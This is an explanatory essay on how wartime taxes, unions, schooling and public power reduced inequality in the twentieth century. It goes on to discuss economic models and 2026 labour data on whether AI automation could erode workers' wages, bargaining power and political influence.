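Breaking up a monopoly can lower prices, but it doesn't by itself raise wages or give poorer people anything to own. Governments and workers have tried to do that more directly, through taxes on the rich, unions, free schools and public electricity. These policies spread between 1914 and the 1970s, and in most rich countries the share of income and wealth at the top fell sharply over the same years. Some of the evidence that policy caused the fall comes from comparisons designed to isolate one cause, but much of it is only correlation.

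### The fall in British top incomes

British tax officials confidentially estimated that the richest 1 percent received 30 percent of the country's pre-tax income in 1911, compared with 18 or 19 percent in France and the United States at about that time. By 1949 the British share had fallen to about 11 percent.

Most of the loss was in income from property, so it fell mainly on landlords and investors. The richest 1 percent got almost three-quarters of their income from land, shares, loans and other assets in 1911, but only 28 percent in 1949. Meanwhile, the gap between the pay of managers and professionals and that of other workers hardly changed between 1913 and 1935. If new machines had been the main cause, by changing the demand for skills, that gap should have changed too.

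Several things hurt British investors and landowners at once. Prices rose by 122 percent between 1913 and 1921, so a fixed bond payment of 100 pounds a year bought less than half as much by the end of that period. Farm rents also lost more than half their real value. During the First World War the government pressed investors to give up their American securities, and afterwards the authorities often restricted new lending abroad. Income from foreign property fell from almost 9 percent of national output in 1911 to 2 percent in 1949.

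Other people gained from some of these losses. The government began to control rents in 1915, when about nine in ten households rented from private landlords. Tenants paid less, and many landlords later sold them the houses cheaply. Wealthy savers, who had fewer good investments to choose from, put money into building societies, which lent it to home buyers. Mortgage debt owed to these societies grew fivefold between 1924 and 1937.

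This evidence shows a correlation. Figures that separate earnings from property income exist for only three dates (1911, 1937 and 1949), so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to taxes, inflation or rent control. The figures also exaggerate the fall, because the top rate of income tax rose tenfold and many owners responded by leaving profits inside their companies, where they didn't count as personal income. But wealth became less concentrated too, so tax avoidance can't be the whole explanation.

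### War and taxes on the rich

Governments could have taxed the rich heavily long before they did. According to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, no country's top rate of income tax was above 10 percent before 1914. The American rate rose from 7 to 77 percent during the First World War. Canada's went from 21.9 percent in 1917 to 72.5 percent in 1920, and France's from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1919. Michigan Radio quotes these figures from the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who also found that extending the vote did little to raise the rates.

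Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the rich* attributes the change to ideas of fairness. Governments were forcing young men to fight while factory owners at home made money from war orders, and campaigners demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match. According to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, Scheve and Stasavage reject the simpler explanation that governments only needed money, because governments could then have raised everybody's taxes, yet in wartime they raised rates on the rich far more than on anyone else.

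War made high taxes on the rich easier to defend, but governments still weighed them against other aims. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* compares 20 rich economies and finds that those whose factories and buildings were badly damaged in war raised these taxes much less, because they wanted investors to pay for rebuilding.

Top tax rates rose much less in neutral countries than in those that fought, which is better evidence that the war raised rates than a simple trend over time would be. The comparison still doesn't reliably measure the war's effect, because countries did not enter the war by chance and there are few of them to compare. A high top rate also doesn't prove that inequality fell, since very few people earned enough to pay it.

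According to Econlib, the theory implies that high taxes on the rich won't return, because modern weapons have made mass armies obsolete. Combined with the finding that railways made mass armies possible, the theory would also mean that technology helped to level incomes, though very indirectly. Military service gave ordinary people a claim on the rich, and that claim weakened once missiles replaced many of the soldiers. Each step in this argument is plausible, but nobody has tested the whole of it.

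### Whether only catastrophe levels wealth

The historian Walter Scheidel makes a broader claim in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017). He names four such events: mass war, revolution, the collapse of states and plague. In a dozen countries that took part in the Second World War, the richest 1 percent's share of income fell by almost a third on average, according to his figures in VoxEU's *Inequality*. The fall was 6 percent in New Zealand, a quarter in the United States and half in France, where 92 percent of the whole decline between 1938 and the early 1980s had happened by 1945.

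Top shares also fell in Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, which stayed out of the war. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, objects that Scheidel leaves Portugal unexplained and says little about several Latin American countries where inequality fell for a time in the 1950s and 1960s. A proper test would count the disasters that did not reduce inequality as well as those that did. Hoyer also suggests that several peaceful reforms, kept up for decades, might together reduce inequality more than any of them has alone.

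Scheidel gives taxes and unions much of the credit for keeping incomes more equal after 1945, so he agrees with the institutions view about how the gains spread in those decades. He is more pessimistic about whether voters can get such policies without a disaster first.

The economist Daniel Waldenström disputes the role of war in the history of wealth, as opposed to income. In 1900 most wealth consisted of farm estates and businesses, which the rich owned. After 1950 it grew mainly in houses and pension funds, which belong largely to ordinary people. The Independent Institute gives these figures in a review of Waldenström's book:

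| Country | Growth in wealth of the richest 1 percent | Growth in wealth of the lower 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3-fold | 24-fold |
| Sweden | 8-fold | 54-fold |
| United Kingdom | almost none | 80-fold |
| United States | 16-fold | 26-fold |

*From 1910 to 2010. Source: Independent Institute.*

The numbers in the last column are large partly because most people owned almost nothing in 1910, but destroying rich people's property cannot have produced them. War can explain why top shares fell so suddenly in some countries, and houses and pensions why they stayed low for decades. Waldenström suggests that democracy, schooling and labour rights helped people to save, but leaves that for future research. The figures describe what people came to own and don't measure the effect of any policy.

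### American unions

The best evidence on a single policy comes from American unions. The official population survey first asked about union membership in 1973, when unions were already shrinking, but opinion pollsters had asked since the 1930s. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) combined more than 500 surveys, mostly by Gallup, covering about 980,000 households. Gallup's early interviewers had talked to too many well-off people and too few Southerners, so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups.

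Union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than similar non-union households. The advantage was greatest for less educated and non-white families. When unions were at their peak, from the 1940s to the 1960s, union households were also less educated than others, so higher union pay went mostly to people who would otherwise have earned little.

Farber and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much of the change in income inequality was due to unions. The first gives every union household the income of a similar non-union one and recalculates the Gini coefficient. This misses any effect on other workers, such as pay rises employers give to keep a union out. The second compares yearly changes in union membership and inequality nationally, and the third does the same state by state.

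| Method | Share of the fall in inequality, 1936–68 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing union incomes | 24 | 10 |
| National trends | 35 | 21 |
| Comparing states | 14–17 | 12–15 |

*Percent of the change in the Gini coefficient. Source: Farber and colleagues.*

All three could mislead if something else, such as a growing car industry, both strengthened unions and narrowed income gaps. Farber and colleagues therefore looked at two sudden changes in federal policy. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected workers' right to organise, and during the Second World War the government promoted unions at firms that received defence contracts. Both policies were national but raised union membership much more in some states than in others, depending largely on the industries already there.

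Inequality fell further in the states where these policies had the greatest effect. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of households with a union member cut the richest tenth's share of income by about 6 points and raised the labour share by about 3. During the Korean War, defence contracts went to mostly the same states, but the government attached no pro-union conditions, and neither union membership nor inequality changed in the same way. Military production is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier result.

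This effect has been measured, but imprecisely. There were only 48 states to compare, and the results for the Wagner Act alone can't rule out that unions had no effect on top incomes. Farber and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in applying their estimates to other periods. Unions in those years organised the largest American companies, including General Motors, Ford and U.S. Steel. This may be why the effect on top incomes was so large, and it helps explain how big companies could grow more important in the 1940s while wages became more equal.

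### Schools

The slowdown in American schooling was sharp. Average schooling rose by about 0.8 years per decade for people born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.3 years per decade for those born between 1951 and 1987. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, estimated what this slowdown did to the college premium, the extra pay of college graduates over people who finished only high school. In their model the premium depends on how fast employers' demand for graduates grows compared with the supply:

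Growth of the college premium = (growth of demand − growth of supply) ÷ 1.62

The number 1.62 measures how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers. The easier it is, the less the premium moves.

| Period | Growth of supply | Growth of demand | Growth of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–79 | 3.07 | 2.72 | −0.22 |
| 1979–2017 | 2.13 | 3.30 | +0.72 |

*Approximate percent a year, for college-educated workers relative to others. Source: Autor and colleagues.*

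Demand grew faster after 1979, when computers were spreading, but the slowdown in supply accounts for 62 percent of the change in the premium's growth. The formula implies that the premium would have risen by only about 0.14 percent a year if supply had kept growing at 3.07 percent a year.

Nobody has observed the demand figure in that calculation. Economists infer it from wages and supply, so it includes everything else that affected graduates' relative pay, such as weaker unions and a lower minimum wage. The evidence is therefore a correlation, although a close one over a century. The model also doesn't fit the 1940s, when the premium fell much further than supply can explain. Autor and colleagues attribute part of that fall to institutions such as unions, as do Goldin and Katz (2007) in *The Race between Education and Technology*.

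Schooling explains less of the recent rise in wage inequality than of the earlier one. The higher pay that college brought accounted for 75 percent of the rise from 1980 to 2000, but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023, according to Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*. Most of the rise since 2000 has come from wider pay gaps among college graduates. Sending more people to college would do little to narrow the gap between, for example, a teacher and a banker who both have degrees.

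### Rural electricity and public power

In 1930 fewer than one in ten American farms had electricity from the grid. A mile of line might serve a hundred households in a city but only three or four farms in the countryside, so private companies saw little profit in building rural lines. The federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed and owned. By 1960 almost every farm had electricity.

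Power lines reached some counties years before others, so economists can compare early counties with late ones. Counties with early access gained farm jobs, farm population and property value, and the benefits exceeded the costs even where few people lived. Lewis and Severnini (2016), in *The Value of Rural Electricity*, found that higher land and housing prices pushed out some urban industries. Later estimates show that early access had little effect on other local businesses at first, but that the early counties grew faster for decades after the whole country had power.

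The federal government also produced electricity itself. From 1933, the Tennessee Valley Authority built dams and sold cheap power in one of the poorest regions of the country. In a 2014 paper, the economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found that factory employment there kept growing long after the federal subsidies ended. They also estimated that other places lost much of what the region gained by attracting industry.

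These effects were measured for places, not for rich and poor people. As with railways, rising property values probably helped landowners more than tenants. The cooperatives spread ownership in a way that railways had not, because customers owned the lines and no holding company could take the profit.

### The United States and continental Europe after 1980

Since 1980, firms in the United States and Europe have bought much the same computers and software. The richest 1 percent's share of wealth rose in the United States, but Waldenström finds that it stayed close to its historic low in France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, with perhaps a slight increase. If computers concentrated wealth wherever people used them, the top share should have clearly risen in Europe too.

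Incomes followed a similar pattern. The *World Inequality Report 2018*, by Facundo Alvaredo and colleagues, estimates that the richest 1 percent received about 10 percent of pre-tax income in both the United States and Western Europe in 1980. By 2016 their share was 20 percent in the United States and 12 percent in Western Europe. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter make different assumptions about untaxed income and find a much smaller American rise, so the gap between the two regions may be narrower.

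The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that using computers is enough to concentrate wealth. It is much weaker evidence for any particular policy, because so many things differed:

- **Taxes.** The United States cut its top rate of income tax from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva found in 2014 that, among 18 rich countries, those with the largest tax cuts also had the largest rises in top income shares. This is a correlation, and governments that cut taxes often made other changes that helped the rich.
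- **Wage bargaining.** Union membership fell in much of Europe too, but collective agreements there often cover people who are not members. In France about one worker in ten belongs to a union, and agreements cover almost everyone.
- **What people own.** Rich families hold more of their wealth in shares, and middle-class families more of theirs in houses. Suppose the richest 1 percent own 20 in shares and 5 in housing, and everyone else owns 15 in shares and 60 in housing. The top share is 25 percent. If house prices double it falls to 18 percent, and if share prices double it rises to 33. Human Progress' *The Rise of Wealth Equality in the West* (2024), an interview with Waldenström, credits Europe's stability to the assets of ordinary people, which gained value along with everything else.
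- **Who made the computers.** Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon are American, and so are most of their founders. European firms used the same software, but the largest fortunes from selling it appeared in the United States.

The last difference is a serious problem for the institutions view. Europe may have stayed more equal partly because it failed to produce companies like these, rather than because it shared their profits better. But a few hundred founders can't explain why ordinary American wages also grew further apart. In a 2022 paper, Thomas Blanchet, Lucas Chancel and Amory Gethin found that Europe is more equal mainly because its incomes are more equal before taxes and benefits. The American system passes a larger share of national income to the poorest half than European systems do. If they are right, schools and wage bargaining probably mattered more than redistribution, though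 taxes can also affect pre-tax incomes.

### Proposals for sharing AI's gains

Most recent proposals for sharing the gains from AI have a precedent in this history. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published a collection of ideas from economists, without endorsing them all. The ideas included national funds that would own stakes in AI companies, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on robots in a report the same month.

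The nearest precedent for a public stake in AI is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. But Alaska owned the land where companies found the oil, so it could charge them from the beginning. No government owns AI in that way, so a government that wanted a stake would have to buy shares at the high prices of a boom or demand them in return for something. In August 2025 the American government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised.

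Sweden took the harder route of compulsion. In 1984 it set up wage-earner funds, which used taxes on profits and payrolls to buy shares on behalf of workers. Business owners opposed the funds from the start, and a new government abolished them in the early 1990s, when they still owned only a small part of the stock market. Politicians can cut back even a popular fund. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the Permanent Fund's dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

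A special tax on AI companies or their computing power would most resemble the taxes on excess profits that governments imposed in both world wars. The public supported those taxes because soldiers were risking their lives. Supporters of an AI tax would need a different fairness argument, which might be that developers trained their models on the public's writing. Wartime governments also controlled the movement of capital, whereas a company today can build its next data centre in another country.

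Another weakness of a tax on computing power is that it ignores profit. Suppose two companies each use $100 million worth of computing, and one makes a profit of $200 million while the other loses $20 million. A 5 percent tax takes $5 million from each. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that if AI displaces workers, governments should rely mainly on taxes on what people buy. These taxes discourage investment less, but they usually take a larger share of poorer people's income, because poorer people spend more of what they earn. Most of the redistribution would therefore have to come from how the government used the money.

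The closest model for helping displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that from 1962 paid for retraining and income support for people who lost their jobs to imports. The economist Benjamin Hyman measured its effect using the differences in how often officials approved applications. Workers who were approved earned about 50,000 dollars more over the next ten years than those who were rejected, although by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year. The programme depended on workers having other jobs to train for. Imports hurt some industries while others kept hiring, but AI may affect many occupations at once.

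The high schools of the early twentieth century are a more hopeful precedent for workers as a whole. According to *Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (2026), societies recovered from every earlier wave of displacement through education, but recovery could take generations. Schools helped when employers wanted more educated people and could say roughly what those people should know. A child who starts school this year will finish a degree in about sixteen years, and nobody can say which skills AI will have left scarce by then. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) describes how American politicians in the 1990s built their policies on the idea that more education led to higher pay, and discusses whether AI could break that link.

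Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, favor acting before people lose their jobs. They want stronger unions, a say for workers in how firms use AI, and taxes that no longer make a machine cheaper than an employee. The Wagner Act is the obvious precedent for stronger unions, and there is good evidence that it reduced inequality. But it worked by helping people bargain over work that their employers needed. If AI removes that need, Bell and Korinek suggest finding other ways to distribute income, and advise governments not to require people to work for it.

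## Labour substitution and the leverage of ordinary people

The Wagner Act helped American workers because General Motors and U.S. Steel could not run their plants without their labour. According to the discontinuity view, AI will end employers' dependence on workers, as no earlier machine did. For this to happen, AI would have to take over nearly all the work that people do, including the new work it creates. Even then, ordinary people would lose political power only if that power had depended on their work.

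### A hundred tasks

Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, each bringing in 1 percent of all income. People do 60 and machines do 40, so the labour share is 60 percent. Machines then take over another 30 tasks, and the labour share falls to 30 percent. Output has to double before total wages return to their original level, which takes 35 years at 2 percent annual growth.

If the new technology also creates 20 new tasks for people, they do 50 tasks out of 120. The labour share is then about 42 percent, and output has to grow by only 44 percent.

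| | Tasks people do | All tasks | Labour share | Output needed for the same total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Machines take 30 more | 30 | 100 | 30 | 200 |
| People also gain 20 new tasks | 50 | 120 | 42 | 144 |
| Ten human tasks left | 10 | 100 | 10 | 600 |
| One human task left | 1 | 100 | 1 | 6,000 |
| No human tasks left | 0 | 100 | 0 | no amount is enough |

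*Labour share in percent. Invented example.*

New tasks raise the labour share only if people do them. If machines could do the 20 new tasks from the start, people would do 30 of the 120 tasks and the share would drop to 25 percent.

The example assumes that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, that all the income from a machine's task goes to its owner, and that a task brings in the same share of income after a machine takes it over. The last assumption matters most, and history contradicts it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If every task had kept an equal share of income, the labour share would have fallen from 67 percent to 19. In their data it fell from 65 to 58. (They measured automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines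 had taken over, a method they call "heroic", so the estimates are rough.)

The labour share held up because machines made the tasks they took over cheap. A spreadsheet does arithmetic that once occupied rooms full of clerks. Companies now spend hardly anything on arithmetic and much more on the people who decide what to calculate.

How far this protects wages depends on whether cheap machine work can stand in for human work. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of machine work leads firms to use 2 percent more of it relative to human work. At an elasticity of 1, each task keeps a constant share of spending, as in the example. Take the stage at which people do 30 of the 100 tasks, and let the machines make the other 70 ten times cheaper relative to the human ones. Then:

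Labour share = 30 ÷ (30 + 70 × 0.1^(1 − elasticity))

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68 percent |
| 1 | 30 percent |
| 2 | 4 percent |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, firms can do little with extra machine work unless they also buy the human work that goes with it, and people end up with a larger share of income than they had when they did 60 tasks. At an elasticity of 2, firms mostly switch to the machines.

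### Whether some work will always need people

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest of the economy "weak links". Calming a patient with dementia through the night is one of their examples of work that people will probably do for decades, and rewiring an old building is another. They simulate three futures:

- If machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, everything else eventually becomes so cheap that almost all income goes to the people who do that 3 percent.
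- If machines can do every task, the capital share reaches 100 percent.
- If the proportion of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the capital share settles at about 36 percent, close to its present level.

So a small amount of work that only people can do would be enough to preserve labour's income, and the people who did it could bring the economy to a halt by striking. Anyone unable to do that work would have nothing to sell. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business since 1950, growth will be almost the same in all three futures for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from growth statistics in the 2020s which future is coming. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the three futures diverges within a few decades.

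*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less comfortable conclusion. Restrepo, who developed the concepts of displacement and new tasks with Acemoglu, assumes that computers will be able to do any kind of work, given enough computing power. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is essential to growth. If only people did this work, it would become more and more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until automating it was worth the cost. Computers therefore end up doing every kind of essential work, alone or alongside people. People may keep some other work to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, but the economy can grow without it.

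Once computers can do a worker's job, her pay depends on what it would cost to replace her. If the computing power needed to do a surveyor's job rents for 80 dollars a day, an employer has no reason to pay a surveyor more than that, even if the economy becomes a hundred times larger. If total wages stay at 60 while output grows from 100 to 10,000, the labour share falls from 60 percent to 0.6 percent, even if nobody takes a pay cut.

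Restrepo even argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without such AI. Workers could always set up a zone where nobody used it and produce what they had produced before, so employers outside the zone would have to pay them at least as much. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if workers have to compete with the AI economy for the land and energy the zone would need, although he expects AI to increase the supply of both. The argument also applies only to total wages, so pay in a particular occupation could still drop suddenly when a new algorithm took over its last task.

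Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, call the gain to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already earn more because of the machines they use. They also question whether workers would receive the value of what they produce if the owners of AI had overwhelming political power. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a different model and find that wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. Scarce minerals and other fixed resources make the outcome worse.

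Restrepo and his critics disagree about wages, but in his model even a high wage would not give people much bargaining power. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a fully automated world "we would not be missed".

Two replies dispute this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will have to check the work of AI systems and take responsibility for it, and that an economy full of unchecked AI work would be hollow. This is plausible for some time, but computers already do part of the checking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that if computing power stops growing, people will keep any essential physical job that would take more computing power to automate than is available. Whether computing power will stop growing, and at what level, is unknown.

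Even in Restrepo's model, the labour share might not approach zero soon. He quotes estimates that a human brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second and that all the world's computers could do about 10^21. At the lower figure for the brain, the computers matched about 100,000 people, and their capacity would have to grow roughly 80,000-fold, or a little over 16 doublings, to match eight billion. This could greatly overstate the growth needed, because a computer may need much less than a whole brain's capacity to do an office job.

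### Hammers and hands

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, connects full automation to the distribution of wealth. It responds to Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that fortunes tend to grow faster than the economy unless wars or taxes reduce them. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. When the rich saved more and bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited the growth of inequality.

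Robots that can make and use their own hammers would remove this limit. The rich could keep adding machines without needing more workers, and almost all income would come from owning things. Income inequality would therefore rise at least to the level of wealth inequality, and probably further, because the rich save more and own most of the shares. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Gini coefficient is 42 for American incomes and 75 for American wealth. The highest on record for incomes in any country is 63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining imported machines with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep global tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

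Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share doesn't have to reach 100 percent and might go from 30 percent to 70 and stop. For the labour share to reach zero, people would have to be worse than machines at every task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour for ever. Investors would pay for that growth only if new machines always earned enough to be worth buying. AI equipment also goes out of date quickly, and better AI shortens its useful life even as it makes workers easier to replace. If savers want a return of 4 percent a year and chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, the chips have to earn about 34 percent a year before anyone wants more of them.

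Albrecht also thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as machines still make them more productive, because investors would build fewer machines and wages would be lower. This is a good reason not to rush into a policy designed for full automation.

Ordinary people could lose much of their political influence well before labour's share of income reaches zero, which Albrecht rightly describes as an extreme case. If capital's share were 70 percent, which he accepts as possible, labour would receive 30 percent of income, about half its share for most of the twentieth century.

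### American office jobs in 2026

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The institute names AI as a possible cause.

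The size of the gap depends on the assumed growth trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the economist Gad Levanon estimated earlier in the year that the gap was about 3 million jobs. He extended the 2015–19 employment growth rate of 1.9 percent a year in finance, information, and professional and business services to 2026. Actual employment was about 8 percent below that trend. If we assume growth of 1.3 percent a year instead, the gap shrinks by roughly half. Nobody knows how fast these industries would have grown without AI, so neither estimate measures AI's effect.

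AI can't have started the decline in white-collar jobs, although it may have prolonged it. The decline began in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few companies used anything like it. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), a summary from February, mentions automation, but also companies that hired too many people during the pandemic and then simplified their operations.

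If companies are using AI instead of hiring, young graduates should be affected first. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that about 63 percent of employed American graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business or financial occupations, compared with 17 percent of workers the same age without degrees. But *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

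Wages may be changing before employment does. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of conversations with the chatbot Claude to see which used AI most. In those occupations, it finds a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest for service workers and other low earners, and there was no significant effect on the highest-paid. Edlich and Slok infer that employers are keeping the gains from AI.

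If this is right, workers are already losing bargaining power while keeping their jobs. But low-paid Americans received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so a return to normal wage growth could look like an effect of AI, particularly among the lowest paid.

These figures are mixed and cover only a few years, so they can't show whether AI will replace most human work. New kinds of work may also not have appeared in the statistics yet. Forecasts don't settle the question either. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that predictions of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely between models.

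Slower hiring could still matter for politics. A thousand workers who lose their jobs at one company know each other and have a common grievance, whereas a thousand graduates the company never hired can't go on strike and have probably never met.

### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

Swedish workers gained bargaining power from electricity in the early twentieth century. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) studies 2,470 parishes between 1900 and 1920. The share of parishes connected to the grid rose from less than 5 percent in 1906 to more than 40 percent in 1916.

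Growing towns might have been more likely to have both power lines and strikes, so Molinder and colleagues used a natural experiment. The Swedish state built large hydroelectric plants at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east and planned to link them. Parishes between the two plants got electricity early because of their location. The researchers compared the change in strikes in 192 such parishes with the change elsewhere. Strikes had followed similar trends in both groups before the lines arrived.

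After a Swedish parish got electricity, the number of strikes rose by about 11 percent and the number of strikers by about 42 percent. Most of the extra strikes were for higher pay. These rose by almost 10 percent, while strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose by 3 percent. Workers almost never struck to stop a machine, and Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in the whole Swedish record that seemed to have that aim.

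Electricity also increased the local workforce by about 11 percent, mainly outside farming. Strikes increased where employers wanted more workers, but only in parishes that already had a lot of industry. Employers in those parishes found it harder to replace strikers, and those who had bought expensive electrical equipment lost more money when it stood idle.

Among farm labourers, by contrast, strikes did not clearly increase, even though large farms needed fewer workers once electric motors threshed and cleaned the grain. English farm workers had rioted when threshing machines took their winter work, but workers gain little by striking when their employer no longer needs them.

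This is the best direct evidence that a technology gave workers leverage, but the estimates for separate industries are too imprecise to show whether the extra strikes there were mainly for higher pay. We also can't tell from the number of strikes how many succeeded. More than 300,000 Swedes took part in the conflict that became the general strike of 1909, and the workers lost so badly that many unions remained weak for years.

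An earlier version of the paper, *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2019), counts 2,336 strikes in 1916–20 and classifies 66 percent of them as demands for higher wages. With wartime inflation, prices rose quickly in those years, so many strikers may only have wanted their pay to keep up. But prices rose in parishes both with and without electricity, so inflation is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

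If AI makes employers want more workers, as electricity did in Swedish industry, it should strengthen those workers' position. If it instead affects most occupations the way electric motors affected farm work, the workers it displaces will have a grievance but little power to act on it.

### Why rulers needed ordinary people

The discontinuity view extends this reasoning from employers to governments. Its political argument has three premises:

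1. Rulers shared power with ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI could end that need.
3. Elections, courts and other protections would fail once rulers no longer had it.

According to the online essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, governments could also need fewer people for fighting and surveillance. Autonomous weapons could replace many soldiers. Police states once employed huge numbers of informants and analysts, any of whom might refuse to cooperate, but software can search camera footage and messages without them.

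As Garfinkel warned, theories of why democracy spread are hard to confirm. The evidence for the first premise is strongest for workers, because of the Swedish strikes and the American unions of the 1930s and 1940s. It is mixed for soldiers, since the vote often came much earlier or later than conscription.

Oil-rich states are a test of the claim about taxpayers. A government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens, so it should have less reason to listen to them. Citizens of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, for example, pay no personal income tax and have very little say in government. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries.

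Oil may not be the cause of this pattern, though. Ruling families governed in the Gulf before oil money arrived. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Venezuela kept an elected government for four decades from 1958 while relying largely on oil. So oil revenue probably helps some rulers stay in power without popular consent, but it doesn't reliably destroy democracy.

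Qatar also shows that workers can be essential and still lack power. Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of its workforce, and the economy would stop without them. But they can't vote or form unions, and the government can deport those who cause trouble. To have power, workers need both an employer who depends on them and the freedom to withhold their work. That freedom comes from law and organisation, which supports the institutions view. Qatar's citizens, meanwhile, enjoy free health care and well-paid government jobs, so losing political power need not make people poor, at least while their rulers choose to be generous.

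### Norway and retired people

Norway is the most encouraging case for those who think protections might hold. It is one of the world's richest oil producers and one of its most secure democracies. The government saves its oil revenue in a public fund worth around 2 trillion dollars, more than 300,000 dollars for each Norwegian, and parliament decides how much of it to spend.

Norway had democratic institutions long before companies discovered its first large oil field in 1969. Parliament gained control of the government in 1884, all men could vote from 1898, and all women could vote from 1913. AI is arriving in many countries that are already democracies, so their position is closer to Norway's than to that of the Gulf monarchies.

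But Norway's government has always needed its people's work. The fund pays for roughly a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxes on an ordinary economy in which most adults work. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large source of income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, but it doesn't show what would happen if the government hardly needed their work at all.

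Retired people come closer to that situation. They have no jobs to strike from and armies don't recruit them, yet politicians treat them with great care. In 1988 Congress made better-off American pensioners pay more for wider health coverage. They protested so strongly that Congress repealed most of the law the next year. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24.

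British governments have treated pensioners much better than other people without jobs. Since 2011 the British state pension has usually risen each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. From 2016 to 2020 the government froze most benefits for people of working age, including the unemployed. Neither group can threaten to stop work, so labour leverage can't explain the difference. Pensioners are numerous and vote reliably, and most voters hope to receive a pension themselves and believe that pensioners have earned theirs.

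Pensioners show that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs, which counts against the claim that other protections must fail once people lose the leverage their work gave them. The example is only partly reassuring, because workers' taxes pay for the pensions and those workers still have leverage. Many pensioners also own their homes. If almost everyone lived like a pensioner, the money would have to come from the owners of AI, who would have no wages to lose and might not expect to need a public pension.

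Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even then. They argue that people can have power because they can cause damage, as well as because others need them, and that societies might find new ways to spread that power, just as people who wanted to stay fit had to start going to the gym when machines took over heavy work. But the power to cause damage is a dangerous basis for a constitution. The Swing rioters suffered heavily for the reform they helped to bring about, and a government with autonomous police and soldiers could put down a revolt much more easily.

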